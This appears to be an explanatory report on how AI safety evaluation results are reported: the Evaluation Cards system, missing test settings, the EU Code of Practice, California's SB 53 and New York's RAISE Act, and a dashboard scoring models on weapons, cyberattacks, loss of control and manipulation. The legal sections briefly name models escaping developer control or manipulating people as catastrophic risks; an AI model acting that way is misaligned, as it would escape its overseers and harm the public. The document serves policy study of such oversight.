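Few organisations have taken up earlier reporting formats, partly because staff had to fill in new forms by hand. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that gathers results people have already published and arranges them in one layout. They chose the fields after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing technical and policy staff. (The paper gives the number of interviews as both 10 and 12.)

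The results come from Every Eval Ever, a community repository. Contributors and automated tools fill it from public leaderboards and common testing software, including HELM. Benchmark descriptions come from another project, Auto-BenchmarkCards. A language model drafts each description from the benchmark's paper and Hugging Face page, and the software then checks the draft for factual errors. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as their size and release date. By June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

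It is harder to recognise when two results concern the same test and model, because sources name them differently. "MMLU-Pro" may also appear as "mmlu pro", and a single model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The software puts every name into lower case, reduces punctuation to a single separator and splits off version numbers. It then searches a table of known names, first for an exact match, then for a match between simplified names, and then for a match after removing any of a short list of endings. If it finds nothing, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to check.

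Each score also has an identifier with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a subset of its questions, and the scoring rule. For example, the identifier for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the test was MATH-500, a smaller version of MATH that Artificial Analysis ran as part of its own index.

Reuel and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 names each for models, scoring rules and benchmarks. The software was right for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of scoring rules and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. They had refined the software's rules on the same data, so it could make more errors on new data. If the software merges two different benchmarks, sound results will seem to contradict each other. If it splits one benchmark in two, a result that two organisations reported will appear to come from only one.

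### One score with and without a card

A results table in a release document usually gives only a model, the name of a test and a number. The next table compares that format with a real record, for Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, that Reuel and colleagues follow through their system.

| Detail | In a typical results table | On the card |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI |
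| Test | GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond, from a named copy on Hugging Face |
| Score | 84.3% | Accuracy of 0.8434, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Who ran it | Not given | Writer, a company that did not build the model |
| Testing software | Not given | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Date | Not given | 18 April 2026 |
| Temperature and maximum length of answer | Not given | A field for each, with a warning if either is empty |
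| Background | Not given | What GPQA covers and how it is scored |

The score in the background row corresponds to exactly 167 correct answers out of 198, the size of the Diamond subset, but its description is for the whole of GPQA, which has 448 questions. A reader who used 448 to calculate the standard error would get 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.6.

Such addresses would be most useful for safety tests that developers have altered, such as OpenAI's filtered version of StrongREJECT. That version should have its own address on a card, so that nobody compares its scores with those from the full test. But this depends on the matching software detecting the difference, which it would be most likely to miss when two tests share a name.

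### What the collection shows

For most results, the software checks whether the record includes the temperature and the maximum answer length, because someone repeating the test would need both. For tests of agents, it also checks for the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of these details, and every agent result lacked both the plan and its limits. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records included 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records included none.

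Some of those blanks may come from how the data was collected, since a leaderboard that copies a developer's score without its settings leaves those fields empty even if the developer published the settings elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues treat the blanks as gaps in the public record, which is fair for anyone who relies on leaderboards, but the zero for developers could understate what their own documents disclose.

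The completeness score needs even more careful interpretation. It is the share of 28 fields, such as a benchmark's purpose, scoring rule and known limits, that contain information, with partial credit for partly filled fields. The median benchmark scored 10.7 percent, or 3 out of 28. Among benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with an automatically written description scored 93 percent, while the other 54 scored 11 percent. Only 211 of all 635 benchmarks have such a description, so the median benchmark has none. A benchmark with an excellent paper would still score about 3 out of 28 until the software had described it. Even a fully described benchmark can't score more than 26, because the fields for preregistration and for whether the test is still maintained are empty for every benchmark.

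Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, though errors in matching names may inflate that share. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same model under the same scoring rule, the scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases (51.9 percent). GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent across three organisations. Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 percent on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8 percent according to Arcadia Impact, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so that gap may partly reflect two different models under one name. The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can produce a gap of that size on a short test.

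Developers were the only source for 0.8 percent of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 percent on agent benchmarks. This unusually low share does not mean that outsiders have checked developers' safety claims, because much of what a system card reports comes from private tests, which a collection of public benchmarks would mostly miss.

Reuel and colleagues also note that the collection leans towards English-language tests and frontier models, and has no structured field for contamination. A card doesn't show whether a score is good enough for a particular use. They worry most that developers will advertise a high completeness score as evidence of a good test, when it reflects only how fully the test is described. They therefore give no grades or pass marks, but accept that they can't prevent this misreading.

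### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce their risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

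The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis studied are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the EU AI Act.

The safety chapter does not require companies to run any specific benchmark. It mentions benchmarks as one possible evaluation method, along with red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations. Evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art", but each company decides which tests meet that standard.

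Benchmark scores have a formal role in one exemption. A company can skip some duties, including the public summary, if its new model counts as "similarly safe" to a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know the reference model's design and capabilities well, so in practice the reference will nearly always be one of its own models. The rule therefore encourages the comparisons with predecessors that already fill system cards.

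The Code does set a minimum list of risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. This rule should help where a company's safety framework lacks numerical thresholds, although a measurable tier doesn't have to be a benchmark score.

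The Code comes closest to a shared format in its rules for the Model Report, which a company must write before it releases a model. The report must describe the tests, how the company ran and scored them, how it got the model's best performance, and how the results compare with human scores where there are any. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded included any such samples.

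The company doesn't have to publish most of this detail. It sends the full report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, and can redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it supplies an interim one. The interim report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to include test results, so the AI Office might not see the scores until three weeks after launch.

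The public gets a high-level summary of the results and safeguards only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that these summaries aid public scrutiny. They show whether a company assessed a risk at all, but a summary could meet the rule without including any scores.

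The transparency chapter of the EU's Code also includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers technical facts about a model, not safety test results, so it would not help anyone compare refusal rates.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places more duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

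These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the other public document, a transparency report that summarises a model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations, and the safeguards.

Developers report other information to the state instead of publishing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

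SB 53 does not name a benchmark or prescribe a format for reporting results. It defines catastrophic risk as the danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Stereotyping and bad medical advice would normally fall outside this definition.

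New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has "substantially identical text", according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Delaney and colleagues note that both state laws require a company to describe its plan for reducing risk and then follow it, but set no minimum standard for the plan. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because breaches of precise thresholds are easier to detect.

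| Question | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name a benchmark? | No | No |
| Does it set a minimum list of risks? | Yes, four | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it |
| Does it set a format for results? | A list of required contents | No, only broad topics |
| What does the public get? | A summary, where necessary | A framework and a report on each new model |
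| What goes to the regulator? | The full Model Report | Summaries of internal-use risks, and incident reports |
| When does it apply? | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York |

The American laws are stricter than the EU Code about publication but less strict about what companies must document. Neither requires a company to publish a score that customers could compare with a competitor's.

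The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state an intention "to create more transparency" but also say that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

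### Two reports that both obey the law

Suppose two large developers release models in California. Developer A writes that its model "remained below our threshold" on a private biology test. Developer B reports 41 percent on the public virology test, with a threshold of 50 percent. Both could satisfy SB 53, and nobody outside the companies could tell which model is more dangerous.

Suppose the law also required a format like STREAM. A would have to add that its test has 120 questions, its model scored 38 percent, its threshold is 60 percent, and human experts averaged 30 percent. B would have to add that experts averaged 22 percent on its test. Readers would learn that both models beat the experts, and they could ask A why it set its threshold at twice the expert score. But they still couldn't rank the models, because A and B used different tests and different groups of experts. B's larger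 lead over its experts could mean a more capable model, an easier test or weaker experts.

A disclosure duty that doesn't require a shared test therefore lets readers check each company's reasoning but doesn't make results comparable, even when it prescribes a detailed format. The main exception is when companies happen to choose the same test and run it the same way.

### Matching public benchmarks to the EU's four risks

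The Code doesn't specify which tests provide evidence about which risk, so researchers have tried to work it out. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025) mapped questions from existing benchmarks to the Code and found substantial gaps in coverage.

Only four of the nine responsible-AI tests listed by the AI Index directly measure a capability related to the Code's specified risks: WMDP and Cybench for weapons and cyberattacks, and MakeMePay and MakeMeSay for manipulation. None measures loss of control. The other five, including BBQ and SimpleQA, mostly concern bias, accuracy and ordinary misuse. The Code lists discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic risk, but a signatory could fulfil its duties on the four specified risks without publishing a score for either.

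In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose 19 public benchmarks that they thought gave the clearest evidence on the four risks. They ran 1,188 questions from these benchmarks on 18 models from nine developers. There were about 300 questions per risk on average, but they note that coverage is uneven.

The original public questions don't count towards the score because models may have seen them in training. The software rewrites each question in four ways, for example by changing its wording or tone, and also places it in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier conversation and some pressure to comply. It marks some answers using fixed rules and uses GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the rest. The next table gives scores out of 100 for six of the nine developers, where higher means safer.

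| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Mistral AI | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

Z.ai has not signed the Code, but it did better on these tests than Google and Mistral AI, which have. The table can't show whether signing made a difference because it doesn't include each company's scores from before the Code. The top-ranked companies also built the two judges, but this is less of a concern because the judges agreed with human raters about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 to 0.82).

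The results also depend on how the dashboard combines the answers. If a model handles four versions of a question safely and fails on the fifth, its average for that question is 80, but its worst case is 0. Switching from the average to the worst case lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop may come from flaws in the rewritten questions. A human checker found that 83 percent of a sample of them still tested the original harm. A model could lose points for sensibly answering one of the others, and in the worst-case view one such loss reduces the score for all five versions to 0.

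Users can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the model's score on a capability index and *w* the weight from 0 to 1, the final score is

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A hypothetical model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 can rank above or below a less capable one with scores of 60 and 20, depending on the weight given to capability. With no weight on capability, the first leads by 80 to 60. With a weight of one half, the first gets √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the second gets √(60 × 80), or about 69. Both orderings make sense, since a capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail, but readers need to know which weight produced the final grade.

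In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 agreed that they understood what a score meant, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues warn that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of compliance with the law.

### Cost, trade secrets and box-ticking

Using the format adds little work, since testers already know their own settings. Following several legal regimes at once takes more work, and shared templates can help. Delaney and colleagues propose one report on internal use that would suit California, New York and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample framework for a fictional developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. The Code also lets smaller companies give less detail. Automated collection, the approach behind Evaluation Cards, saves work only when the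 developer has already published the details.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some information, such as the methods that got the best performance out of a model. Under the EU's approach, the regulator sees everything and the public sees a summary, which protects companies but prevents public comparison. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The same rule would be sensible for test results, because a reader who knows that a company withheld its prompts can at least judge whether the score depends on them.

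The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to fill in fields could encourage box-ticking, with well-documented tests that reveal little. Companies told Reuel and her colleagues that they already run some tests mainly to comply with rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have access to non-public information and choose their own criteria, instead of checking only the tests a company has picked.

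Audits would meet the objection better than longer forms, but auditing is a young field. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, placing the best current practice at the first and considering the top two not yet feasible. They also worry that auditing could itself become a checkbox exercise. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so two developers audited at the same level could have models that differ greatly in safety.

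The EU Code's rules on independent evaluation could produce comparable results more directly. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A university group with access from several signatories could run the same test on all their models with reduced safeguards and publish the results. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so the group would have to apply to each one separately, and any company that refused would be missing from the comparison.
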